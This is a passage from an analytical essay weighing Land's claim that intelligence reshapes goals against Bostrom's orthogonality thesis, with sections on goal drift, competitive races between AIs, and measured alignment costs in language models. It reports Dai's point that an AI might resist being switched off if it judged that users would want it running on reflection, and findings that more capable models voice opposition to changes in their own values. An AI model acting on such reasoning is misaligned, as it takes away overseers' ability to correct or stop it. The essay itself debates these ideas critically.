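which means that $p$ must be above about 92%. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't tell Gandhi to refuse every pill that might change him. But Land stipulates that Gandhi can't anticipate the changes, and in that case he has no good way to estimate $p$. Unless he already wants intelligence for its own sake, the story gives him no reason to gamble.

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that Gandhi has more than two options. Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to subvert his values. He could first try to work out what values are, so that he would know what "preserving" or "subverting" them means. Or he could study which methods of thinking tend to reach correct philosophical conclusions before applying any of them to his own values. Dai found it odd that none of this had occurred to Land.

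Taylor replied that the pill was never realistic, and that what Dai recommended would have the same effect, because thinking about the nature of ethics makes people wiser and changes their values. Dai wasn't convinced, because some people think about the nature of ethics, conclude that there are no moral facts, and decide to keep the values they have. He considered those people overconfident, but he thought they showed that nobody yet knows whether thinking correctly about ethics must change a person's values.

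Dai's options all take time. An AI with no rivals has that time, so if the danger comes only from reflection, his objection seems to me a good answer to Land. But if rivals were close behind, the AI might have to take the quickest route to greater intelligence and could then make little use of the safer ones.

In the same discussion, a defender of Land cited as evidence a series of increasing intelligence that runs from a thermostat through a mosquito, a rat and a chimpanzee to a human. Curiosity and the desire for complexity also increase along the series, and morality changes to accommodate them. But kinship to humans increases too, so we can't tell whether intelligence or kinship explains the trend. Armstrong looked instead at differences among scientists, who are all highly intelligent. Darwin was very humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, Wernher von Braun was amoral, and a few did real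 evil. If intelligence pulled values strongly in one direction, these scientists' values should have been more alike. But the human range of intelligence is narrow, and an effect too weak to notice among scientists could still be large in a superintelligence.

### When a goal stops making sense

Tegmark had a better argument than the one about growing up. Suppose that programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by making people more compassionate and increasing church attendance. Later it reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that souls do not exist. Nobody has tampered with the goal and the AI does not try to change it, but the goal no longer refers to anything in the AI's picture of the world. Bostrom's argument does not solve this problem, because the AI can preserve the wording of its instructions perfectly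 and still not know what to do.

Tegmark suspected that the same would happen to other goals, including "maximize the meaningfulness of human life". But many goals survive such discoveries. When physicists found that tables are mostly empty space, people went on using them as before, because the word "table" still referred to the same objects.

In cases between souls and tables, the old idea only roughly fits the new picture. Taylor compares this to believing that a house has certain rooms, connected in a certain way, and then discovering that it has more rooms and different connections. The old map can be matched to the new one only by stretching it, and there may be several ways to do that. An AI in this position would have to make choices that its original goal doesn't settle. Taylor has studied attempts to find a principled method for making these choices and considers all the attempts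 unsatisfying. Dai answered that this is very weak evidence that the problem can't be solved, and that someone might yet find a general method for carrying goals from any picture of the world to any other.

Losing a goal in this way wouldn't turn an AI into an intelligence optimiser. Armstrong points out that an agent can pursue even a logically impossible goal. An AI whose goal is to disprove a basic rule of logic would soon see that it needs to show that logic is inconsistent, and could try to do that. The heaven AI might keep looking for souls in places it hadn't checked, settle for the nearest substitute, such as making people kinder, or stop acting altogether. Land needs a further reason to think the AI would choose intelligence instead.

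Tegmark argued that the only goals we know how to program that are sure to stay well defined, however intelligent an AI becomes, are those expressed in purely physical terms. His examples include the computing capacity of the universe and the AI's ability to predict the future, which are both close to the goals of Land's unconstrained AI. But another example is the fraction of all matter that takes the form of a particular organism, such as the bacterium E. coli. The goal of filling the universe with bacteria would be as durable as the goal of filling it with computers, so the need for a goal to stay well defined doesn't favour intelligence over every other goal.

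It does seem to put Friendly AI at a disadvantage. Tegmark found no goal that was both definable in this way and desirable. He wrote that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so a superintelligence with a rigorous goal could probably pursue it better without us. A reader commenting on a draft of the 2026 essay in Land's defence similarly suggested that engineers might be able to write a narrow goal into verified code and burn it into a chip, but that a broad aesthetic goal may contain contradictions that nobody notices until later. The flourishing AI could therefore have more trouble keeping its goal than the paperclip AI.

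One way to reduce the problem is not to give the AI a fixed description of what is good. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, for example, suggest an AI that works out what people would value if they knew more. Such an AI could treat the discovery about souls as something its makers would have wanted to know, and ask what believers had hoped for from heaven. It would still depend on the ideas of a person and of valuing something, and those might need extending too, for instance if people began to copy their minds into computers. But people already argue about such cases and sometimes make progress, and an AI that joined the argument would not have abandoned them.

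### The obliqueness thesis

Bostrom's word "orthogonal" suggests a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where an agent can become more intelligent while its goal stays the same. Land preferred to speak of a diagonal, but never stated this precisely. Taylor formulated his view as the diagonality thesis, which holds that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She rejects both this thesis and the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Her own obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same.

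One of her reasons is that an agent's preferences must change somewhat as it becomes more intelligent, because they must become more consistent. Perfectly consistent beliefs and preferences require more calculation than any limited mind can do in a complicated world, so an agent of low intelligence won't have them. A highly intelligent agent will come close, because rivals could otherwise exploit it, as they could exploit Omohundro's traveller who goes round in circles. This argument is convincing, but the change is modest, since an agent could make its preferences about paperclips consistent and still want paperclips.

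A second reason is that an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose that an agent chooses the action $a$ that gives the highest total

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability it gives to the world being in state $w$, and $U(a,w)$ is how much it values the result of taking action $a$ in that state. Now imagine a second agent. For each state, multiply the first agent's probability by some positive number $k(w)$, and divide its values by the same number. Dividing the new probabilities by a constant $Z$ makes them add up to one. The second agent's total is

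$$\sum_w \frac{P(w)\,k(w)}{Z}\cdot\frac{U(a,w)}{k(w)} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

This is the first agent's total multiplied by a constant, so both agents rank all actions in the same order and always do the same thing. For example, two farmers will plant the same crops if one thinks wet and dry years are equally likely and cares equally about the harvest in each, while the other thinks a wet year is twice as likely as a dry one but cares half as much about the harvest in a wet year as in a dry one.

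Taylor infers that if an agent's beliefs change as it becomes more intelligent, its values are unlikely to be separate and unaffected. She considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency, and I agree. It shows that an observer can't separate beliefs from values by watching what an agent does, but an engineer who could look inside the agent might still find its goal stored separately from its forecasts.

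Her third reason comes from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Many simple programs bet on the statements in a market, and a theorem prover settles the bets as it finds proofs. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, so nothing forces their probabilities towards a particular figure, and two such markets might end up with very different figures. Yet those probabilities still move over time, because they have to fit with the probabilities of other statements, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. Taylor thinks an advanced AI's values would behave similarly, changing over time without converging on one answer. Logical induction would take far too much computing to run in practice, so for now it shows only that a mind could work like this.

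For Friendly AI, how much an AI's goals change matters more than whether they change at all. Taylor guessed that goals and intelligence are about three degrees apart, which is almost Land's diagonal, but she said she didn't know what this angle would measure. Her arguments are compatible with either a small or a large change.

Dai asked Taylor what followed in practice. He argued that alignment is as important as ever, as long as mature superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values are close to ours. Taylor thinks people have less influence over the outcome than Dai supposes, because their values would have to be translated into terms a superintelligence could use, and the translation would differ from the original. She considers it impossible to align a superintelligence with human values as they already exist. She would rather people thought about modest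 increases in intelligence and tried to limit how far their values drift at each step.

If she is right, nobody can build a Friendly AI that preserves today's opinions forever, but Muehlhauser and Bostrom never wanted one. Her view still allows for a Friendly AI whose values descended from ours, and which we might come to endorse if we understood what it understood. Boyles and Joaquin (2020) are more pessimistic. Their short reply to Muehlhauser and Bostrom, *Why friendly AIs won’t be that friendly*, concludes that superintelligent AIs, if they arise, won't be that friendly in the end. Reaching that conclusion from obliqueness would require showing that the drift is large and leads away from concern for humans.

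### Whether goals drift towards intelligence

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts Taylor's point that beliefs and values don't separate neatly, but adds that goals change in a particular direction. It grants that a paperclip AI is possible ("logical orthogonality") but rejects the claim that such goals remain a plausible result of actual training, self-modification and competition ("empirical orthogonality"). It argues that among agents that arise, improve themselves and compete in complex surroundings, selection favours goals that lead directly to more intelligence, more options and a better understanding of the world. The author thinks that if goals converge on anything, it will be intelligence optimisation.

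The essay uses human history as evidence that reflection changes goals. Evolution gave people urges to explore the next valley and to gain status among their neighbours. With enough intelligence, those urges led to maps of the cosmic microwave background, Antarctic expeditions and people who ruin their lives over chess. The author concludes that goals become more general as thinking improves, and that we shouldn't expect an AI to understand gravity yet pursue its goals as rigidly as a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

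These examples don't clearly show that anyone's final goals changed. A physicist who wants the admiration of colleagues may want just what a hunter wanted and get it in a new way. Only the instrumental goals would then have changed, as Bostrom would have predicted. The author replies that an urge which can produce category theory is no longer the literal urge that evolution gave us. This reply has some merit, since some people do seem to love mathematics for its own sake. But many others are as fond of food, flirting and gambling as ever, as the author admits, and billions of people have lived in technological societies without coming to value intelligence above everything else.

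One commenter objected that the essay attacked the wrong claim, since neither form of the orthogonality thesis concerns which goals competition favours. The commenter said it was trivially false that every goal is equally likely to emerge when minds grow in a competitive environment, and added that people on LessWrong had long discussed how an agent's goals can break down when its picture of the world changes.

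I think the critic is right about what the thesis says, but the author had some reason to think that people read more into it. In a small poll from another forum, cited in the discussion, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies that intelligence and final goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Sixteen people are too few to show much about general opinion, but their answers make it harder to claim that nobody holds the view the essay attacks. The objection also does not refute the essay's forecast about competition.

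Another commenter made a deeper criticism, that pursuing more intelligence could lead to many different outcomes. An AI that tried in good faith to keep making diamonds as it became more intelligent would have to revise its idea of a diamond several times. It could still pursue something like its original goal, but it might end up doing any of many different things with the universe. The goal of becoming more intelligent is just as open-ended, because there are endlessly many kinds of mathematics to pursue and ways to be a thinking being. Two AIs that both pursued it could disagree about nearly everything else, and the essay doesn't rule out that one of them might care about people.

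The commenter's point also weakens the contrast between paperclips and intelligence as goals. An AI has to reinterpret both as it learns more, so if reflection can undermine the paperclip goal, it isn't obvious why it wouldn't undermine the intelligence goal too.

### Preferences in language models

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists several findings that would count against its thesis, two of which concern whether goals last. Increasingly capable models might keep their literal training targets even as their picture of the world changes greatly, or self-modifying systems might protect the goals they inherited without drifting towards a general interest in keeping their options open. Existing experiments on language models are only indirect evidence on this, because they measure what models prefer rather than what happens to a goal as a single model becomes more intelligent.

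In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) had language models choose which of two described outcomes they preferred. They asked the same questions in different orders and tried to fit each model's answers to a single scale of value. Larger and more capable models gave answers that fitted such a scale better, and were less likely to prefer outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is what we would expect if Taylor's argument about consistency is right.

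The team also asked about futures in which the model's own values had changed. More capable models tended to express stronger opposition to large changes. This could be an early form of the motive to preserve one's goals, which would support Bostrom, but the models were only answering questions and had no chance to protect or revise their values. People generally dislike the thought of having their values altered, and a larger model may be better at reproducing that attitude from its training text. Developers may also have trained the models in different ways, so size may not be the only cause.

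In the same work, the researchers retrained a model so that its preferences matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the new preferences carried over to questions it hadn't seen in training. Developers could therefore still deliberately change that model's preferences from outside. An AI that rewrites itself would have to make such changes to itself, and the experiment didn't test whether it would choose to.

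## Whether human-compatible goals make an AI less capable

An AI that kept its concern for people could still lose to a rival if that concern slowed it down. Step 3 of the argument is that if human desires affect an AI's self-improvement at all, they slow it. Whether this is true depends on what the desires do inside the AI, and "constrained" can mean very different things.

### Four meanings of "constrained"

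An AI might be under four kinds of constraint, which don't all affect self-improvement in the same way: it might have human flourishing as its final goal; follow a rule that forbids certain acts, such as lying, whatever it could gain by them; have to wait for a person's approval before acting; or have a duty to keep human beings alive and well. A single AI could be under all four at once.

A final goal of human flourishing need not slow an AI's self-improvement, because a better algorithm helps with curing diseases as much as with making paperclips. The goal slows the AI down only once it starts using resources to help people instead of improving itself. The size of the slowdown therefore depends on how long the AI can postpone that help, and an equally urgent goal unrelated to people would slow it just as much.

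A rule slows an AI only if it forbids something that would have been the fastest way forward. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the AI, $F$ the ones the rule forbids, and $g(a)$ the capability it would gain from action $a$. The rule costs it

$$\max_{a \in A} g(a) \;-\; \max_{a \in A \setminus F} g(a)$$

which is never negative, and is zero whenever the best action is a permitted one. A rule against torture would hardly ever matter to an AI that is designing a computer chip. A rule against deception might matter often, if the AI needs money and hardware from people who would refuse to help if they knew its plans.

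The formula assumes that the rule doesn't change how others behave, but sometimes it would. For example, people lend more readily to a borrower who cannot cheat them. The formula also assumes that the AI knows which action is best. If the AI is prone to misjudge, a rule may stop it from making a serious mistake.

Having to wait for human approval slows almost any AI, and the delay matters more as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes ten days to design an improvement to itself and people take one day to review it. The review makes each round 10% longer. If the AI later needs only an hour to design an improvement and the review still takes a day, each round lasts 25 hours instead of one, and an equally able rival that doesn't wait for review completes 25 rounds in the same time. Reviewers could shorten the delay by approving whole plans instead of single steps, or by having other AIs help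 them check. But as long as some part of every round runs at human speed, that part limits how fast the AI can improve.

Keeping people alive and well takes resources, because they need food, clean air, a tolerable climate and protection from anyone who would harm them. This is a heavy burden for an AI that has only the Earth to work with, since it can't cover the farmland with data centres. But people's needs are roughly fixed, while the AI's resources may grow enormously. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could leave the whole planet to its inhabitants and lose very little. The duty to look after people is therefore the greatest disadvantage in an early, close race on Earth.

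### Gathering power first and spending it later

A capability-neutral goal is a final goal that does not slow its owner's gain in intelligence or power. Paul Christiano makes the main argument that good goals can be capability-neutral in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size can follow an analogous one and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to use it for, as with money.

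The name comes from the mathematics of games. In some symmetrical games, an extra move can never hurt a player. Suppose the second player in such a game had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would be guaranteed to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

The proof works because both players can make the same moves. AIs may not have the same options, since a rule against lying, for example, restricts only the AI that follows it. Christiano therefore offers an assumption rather than a theorem.

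Christiano named the assumption because an argument by Jessica Taylor depended on it. Suppose that people control 99% of the world's resources, split among 99 groups with 1% each, and an AI with alien goals controls the other 1%. If every group can do whatever the AI does to gain influence, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, and people as a whole should expect to keep 99%. On this argument, people's values don't put them at a disadvantage, but how much of the future they control depends on how much they start with, so they should expect only 1% if they start with 1%.

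In the comments, Wei Dai argued that the word "assumption" was misleading, because somebody would have to make it true by building AIs that could follow such strategies on people's behalf. He thought this was worth attempting only if it wasn't too hard and if influence acquired now could later get people most of what they really want. The second condition fails if what they want can't wait. Christiano replied that he meant something one could assume within a larger argument, but he agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

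A subtler objection in the same discussion was that the paperclip AI is trying to make paperclips, not to acquire influence, and finds its strategies by working backwards from the goal of making paperclips. An AI that serves its users' wishes and has no long-term goal of its own can't do this. Christiano replied that he was assuming good plans for having a long-term effect can be translated into plans for acquiring flexible influence, and that he was interested in how the translation might fail. The objection has little force against Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense, because an AI whose own goal is flourishing can work backwards from that goal.

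### What a goal weighs

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, had already argued for the same conclusion in 2012, using the physics of space travel. He imagined two advanced civilisations starting to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Since the Locusts spend nothing on happiness, one might expect them to take nearly everything.

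Shulman replied that the Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast as the Locusts by waiting to create happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies they could. Both civilisations would send out self-replicating probes. Each probe would need an AI, astronomical records for navigation, and a huge library of technical knowledge. Adding an instruction to create good lives at the end might increase this data by one part in a billion. Since the data would be only a small part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between the stars would make far more difference.

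He admitted that even this tiny handicap would be decisive if the race went on forever. But the race has an end, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. He also didn't think the instruction would decay as it was copied, because computers can compare duplicates and correct errors far more reliably than living cells can.

The economist Robin Hanson, who had described how colonists might burn up the resources of space in a race, agreed that patient colonists could do this but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe was fortunately a different problem from finding a human that patient. Another reader thought the colonists might have to use all their resources to defend what they had taken. Shulman pointed out that stars are very far apart, and that colonists who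 feared an attack could at least use up their resources quickly.

These figures are order-of-magnitude guesses, and they describe probes that have finished developing, whereas Land's claim is about minds that are still improving themselves. Even so, a goal would take up very little room in a self-improving mind that already holds most of what anyone knows, though it could still take up much of that mind's attention. Shulman's civilisations also start out equally advanced, so his example leaves out the period that matters most for Friendly AI, when the first powerful AIs share one planet with each other and with us.

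### Labour, values and what they protect

An AI tied to people won't necessarily lose just because people are slow and fragile compared with machines. Carlsmith's 2025 talk explains why by separating labour from the values that direct it, and both of these from the things those values are about. In his example, parents hire a security guard to protect their children during the night. The guard does the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they love. Whether an intruder gets in depends on the guard's strength, so it makes no difference if the parents are frail.

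Today these often coincide, since many people work to support themselves, but Carlsmith expects that to change. He thinks that at the limits of technology, biological humans will be wildly uncompetitive at almost every kind of work, and that keeping human labour important to the economy would require massive restrictions on competition. But AIs could do the work in service of human values. In the future he sketches, everyone has an AI assistant that earns money and fights wars for them, then returns with resources to use as they please. He finds this picture strange and isn't sure that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a human mind, but he thinks the idea has some merit.

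His example also helps explain why the four constraints differ. If the AI's goal is human flourishing, human desires correspond to the parents' love, which doesn't weaken the guard. A rule is like an order not to fire a gun in the house. A duty to get approval is like having to wake the parents before challenging anyone, which makes them do part of the guarding. A duty to keep people alive is like having to protect the children, who are fragile however good the guard is and whom a kidnapper can threaten.

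### Waiting for approval without falling behind

Dai thought the need for approval was a serious problem for Christiano's own plans. Christiano wanted AIs to be corrigible, which roughly means that they leave people in control and able to correct them. Dai argued that a corrigible AI would have to respect its user's short-term preferences, including mistaken ones. Unaligned AIs could exploit those mistakes. They could also use strategies too complex or subtle for the user to understand, and a user can't copy a strategy without understanding it. He concluded there was a "fundamental tension" between corrigibility and long-term success.

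Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something like a wish for the AI to acquire flexible influence and leave the user in control of it, not an order to start a car company because cars are profitable. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writings had used much narrower examples, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe, and on broad ones to argue that it would be competitive.

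According to Christiano, the narrow examples described only one stage of training. The final AI would learn from an even smarter AI, which would judge which resources were worth having by drawing on everything that unaligned AIs knew. The final AI would serve the preferences its user would have on reflection, so the user wouldn't need to follow every step.

This makes the AI faster, but mostly because it asks for approval less often. Dai noticed that such an AI might resist its user's physical attempts to switch it off if it believed that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano thought that people's preferences include a preference for staying in control, and that if a well-calibrated AI decided not to be corrigible, it should be right on average. Even if that is true, someone who wanted a veto would not be satisfied with an AI that was right on average about whether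 to obey that veto.

Dai also distinguished plans that a person can understand from plans that a person can only evaluate with help from other AIs. If people had to understand every plan, an AI could not use any strategy beyond human comprehension. Requiring only that people evaluate each plan would still allow such strategies, and might be only a small disadvantage if evaluation was quick. Neither of them estimated how long evaluation would take, although the disadvantage of requiring approval largely depends on it.

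### The computing cost of an unrelated goal

A goal about people might slow an AI's thinking even if it need not slow its plans. The 2026 essay in Land's defence makes this claim about the paperclip AI, which has to keep matching a rough human idea of bent wire to its changing picture of the world. The author calls this extra work an alignment tax.

If Shulman is roughly right, an AI needs almost no resources to store a human-compatible goal. It also doesn't have to think about the goal all the time. To choose between two cooling systems for a data centre, it would compare how much computing power each allows for the same energy, and an AI with any other goal would do the same. People do most of their work without constantly thinking about what they want their wages for.

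The computing power an AI spends on interpreting its goal also matters only as a share of its total. If an AI with a million processors uses a thousand of them to work out what flourishing requires, it gives up 0.1% of its capacity. If it grows to a billion processors and still needs only a thousand, it gives up one part in a million. The share would stay the same only if the work of interpreting the goal grew as fast as the AI.

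The work of figuring out what human flourishing requires might grow quickly for a while. A more powerful AI affects more people in more ways, so more of its decisions bear on their welfare. Flourishing is also far more complicated than a paperclip, and an AI that learns more will find more reasons to revise its idea of flourishing. But large revisions, like those prompted by discovering that there are no souls, should be fairly rare. Once one copy of the AI has worked out how to respond, the others can use the answer. An AI that is still gathering resources can also leave many of the details until it is ready to use those resources, though it can't postpone working out what people who are already alive need.

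The unconstrained AI would also have to interpret its goal. It would have to decide whether a change that made it better at chess and worse at chemistry had made it more intelligent. An AI with something else to achieve can compare changes by how much they would help it do that. So the two AIs might need similar amounts of computation, though nobody has measured this, and it isn't certain which would need more.

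### Rivals that only want to grow

Carlsmith's more worrying examples are cases where a good AI could easily work out what its rival is doing, but would defeat its own purpose by copying it. The rival he worries about most, like Shulman's, wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. Both call such rivals locusts, although by the end of his talk Carlsmith regretted the word because it implies a pest, and suggested "power maximiser" instead.

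Suppose an AI could reach the next galaxy 1% sooner by burning all of the one it is in. The paperclip AI would normally refuse because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, and the flourishing AI would refuse too. The locust only wants to spread, so it would burn the galaxy and get ahead. The other two could keep up only by burning the galaxies they wanted to use.

They couldn't make a deal with it either. Two AIs that both have uses for a galaxy can see that a wasteful race leaves them worse off and agree to slow down. The locust would gain nothing from such an agreement, because it wants to burn resources.

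Shulman had partly answered this. The Eudaimonians would also burn resources early on, whenever doing so let them reach more new star systems than it used up. Only the locust would keep burning resources when there was nothing left to gain, and by then the race would be nearly over. Its advantage therefore comes only from this extra burning, and how much speed that adds is a physics question that nobody can yet answer.

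Land's unconstrained AI isn't quite a locust, though Carlsmith suggested that Land was interested in something close to one. The AI's goal is to become more intelligent, which takes matter and energy. If it burns a galaxy for speed, it can't use that galaxy for thinking. It would therefore face the same trade-off as the paperclip AI, and might even agree to slow down. The locust is a problem for Friendly AI, but it would also be a problem for the AI that Land expects to win.

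One commenter on the talk doubted that locusts would do so much damage. The commenter thought it about 80% likely that space favours defence, meaning that whoever reaches some resources first can hold them cheaply. Places in space are far apart and expensive to reach, so an attacker would have to spend much more than a defender. On this view, if nobody did anything to stop the locusts, about 20% of the future's value would be lost in expectation:

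$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$$

This treats the loss as zero if defence wins and total if it doesn't. Zero looks too low, because a good defence protects only what an AI already has, and a faster locust could still take unclaimed galaxies first. The commenter also mentioned two complications. The most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge, and there was around a 40% chance, in the commenter's view, that an AI could cause vacuum decay. This is a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, so a rival with few resources might be able to ruin everyone. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people were about wars in space, and the 80% is a personal judgement that isn't based on a model.

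The estimate also has little bearing on Earth, where rival AIs might depend on the same power stations and networks and an attacker wouldn't have to travel far. If locusts are dangerous to Friendly AI, they may be most dangerous on Earth.

Someone would first have to produce a locust. Shulman thought that launching the first probes would take an enormous collective effort, and that few people would support a plan that creates nothing anyone values. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that the first locusts would probably be only half locusts, with some other aims. Carlsmith replied that competition would still push them toward becoming full locusts, because valuing power for its own sake may be an advantage at every stage.

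But he also admitted that he had chosen the opponent to suit his argument. Good values would almost certainly be at a disadvantage against some possible set of values, so one can always imagine a rival that beats them, but real competition might never produce that rival. He also didn't think agents could be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. This is a problem for Land's claim that the intelligence optimiser beats every other mind in all circumstances.

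### Other ways good values could lose

Carlsmith's other examples are features of good values that could hold an AI back even against a less extreme rival.

The most familiar constraint is a moral rule, such as the one against lying. As Carlsmith says, the good side in fiction usually wins despite following such rules, but we can't count on that. One reply is that a bad AI could have rules of its own, in which case it would have no advantage. Another is that developers who worry that rules would put their AI at a disadvantage could give it only a goal. Carlsmith notes that the strategy-stealing assumption comes from people who already judge acts by their results. Someone who believes that lying is wrong in itself won't accept the second reply, because they don't want an AI that lies for good ends.

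Even an AI with no rules to follow could be held back by its goals. The fastest route to power might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, and an AI that wants flourishing has a reason to avoid these that its rival lacks. It might accept the harm if the whole future was at stake, and it would then keep up, but people would suffer in the meantime. It is hard to tell how common such harmful strategies are. Some people expect humane arrangements to be competitive because liberal societies have done well, but Carlsmith answers that this evidence covers about a hundred years and only a few of the possible political systems.

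Protecting people takes resources, and it also gives rivals a way to coerce the AI. A rival could threaten a city to make a Friendly AI surrender its computers, but the same threat would not influence the paperclip AI. A Friendly AI could reduce the danger by defending people well, or by becoming known for never giving in to threats. The second policy works only if the AI is prepared to let the city die, which violates its duty to protect people. A Friendly AI would be at a disadvantage until it was strong enough to prevent anyone from carrying out the threat.

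An AI also has to use resources to stop its values from drifting as it changes itself and builds successors. A rival that didn't care what its successors wanted could skip this work. Shulman's point about correcting errors is a good answer when successors are exact copies, but a weaker one when they are new designs, because no one can compare a new mind with its predecessor bit by bit. But a rival that did nothing to prevent drift would soon have successors with many different aims, and they might well fight each other. Land's AI would also have to prevent drift if it cares whether its successors keep pursuing intelligence.

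Persuasion could favour either side. Carlsmith thinks it may be easier to persuade people of some values than of others. If the easiest values to spread were bad ones, good AIs would have fewer allies. But while humans still control most of the world's money and hardware, a good AI can offer them a good future, which a locust could do only by lying. This suggests that the rule against lying would matter most in this early period.

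The last disadvantage is that reflection takes time. An agent that never asks whether its strategy causes suffering can act at once, while a more reflective one stops to find out. Carlsmith notes that the first may win even if it is making a mistake by its own standards. The commenter who estimated the damage from locusts added that a race to launch probes would put reflective people at a similar disadvantage. Caution can also prevent disasters, but in a race with a single prize, a reckless competitor may get lucky, and if there are many reckless competitors, one of them probably will.

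People may also care less about the distant future than an AI does. Christiano thought this would give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage without changing how the competition worked afterwards. Dai objected that a single advantage could still lose us much of the universe's potential value. Christiano shared some of this concern, and was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

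### Which constraints are close to neutral

A final goal of human flourishing has almost no effect on an AI's capability if most of what the goal requires can be done later. It adds little to what the AI has to store or compute, and it gives the AI the same reason to improve itself as any other ambitious goal would. It would be a disadvantage against a locust, but so would the paperclip goal and probably the goal of becoming more intelligent.

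Moral rules vary more in how much they limit an AI. A rule that forbids only acts with no strategic use doesn't limit it at all, and one that makes others trust the AI may help it. A strict rule against deceiving anyone could put the AI at a large disadvantage when its opponents are deceiving everyone, and the size of that disadvantage depends as much on what the opponents do as on the AI itself.

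Keeping people alive and well takes a significant share of an AI's resources at first, but could take almost none later if the AI survives long enough to expand. Having to wait for human approval, by contrast, is a small handicap while AIs work at roughly human speed and a growing one as they get faster, unless people learn to check plans much more quickly than they can understand them.

Step 3 is therefore true of some constrained AIs and false of others. Yudkowsky wanted concern for humans to be among the AI's own goals, and a goal is the kind of constraint that can slow an AI least. But a Friendly AI would probably have to protect people from the start, and makers who were unsure whether they had given it the right goal would have good reason to keep a veto over its actions. So the constraints that slow an AI most are the ones its makers would most want during an early race, when they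 are least sure of their work and delay is most dangerous.

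## What alignment has cost in AI systems so far

Since 2021, researchers have measured how much ability language models lose when developers train them to behave as people want. They usually test a model, train it further on examples of good conduct, and test it again. If the model does worse the second time, the difference is an alignment tax on its capability. Developers may also need more computing power or time.

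### Capability

The earliest results were encouraging. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment measures did not compromise the performance of large models, and that the benefits grew with model size. One such measure was prompting, or adding text to the model's input to show it how to behave. This was a mild test because prompting leaves the model itself unchanged.

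In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned to predict text, and trained it to do what users asked. Contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked models' answers. A second network learned to predict these rankings, and the team trained GPT-3 to write answers that this network would score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

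The new model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for reading comprehension, common-sense inference and translation from French. The team then mixed some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the new training, which reduced all of the losses. InstructGPT now beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still trailed on two reading tests and on translation.

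Yet the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answer about 85% of the time, or about 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. By the team's count, classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The training improved results for customers who wanted a short story and slightly worsened them for those who wanted a translation from French. Neither task has much to do with designing a better AI, the ability that matters in Land's argument.

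A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that the effect depended on model size. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, picking the more helpful one in some conversations and the more harmful one in others, where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The team then trained models to give the helpful kind of answer and avoid the harmful kind. Afterwards, small models did much worse on a wide range of benchmarks. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when a test gave them only the question, and about as well as before when it also gave them solved examples. Models already trained on computer code became better at programming.

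Solved examples in a prompt show a model what the questioner wants. If alignment training helps only when the prompt lacks them, it has probably taught the model to understand requests without adding much new ability. That is useful to anyone who gives the model instructions, but it isn't evidence that alignment makes an AI more intelligent.

Bai and colleagues also found that one part of alignment could interfere with another. Networks that learned which answers crowdworkers judged more helpful did much worse than chance at predicting which ones they judged less harmful, and vice versa. An assistant can avoid all harm by refusing to help. Larger networks learned both sets of judgements better, which again suggests this sort of conflict shrinks as models grow.

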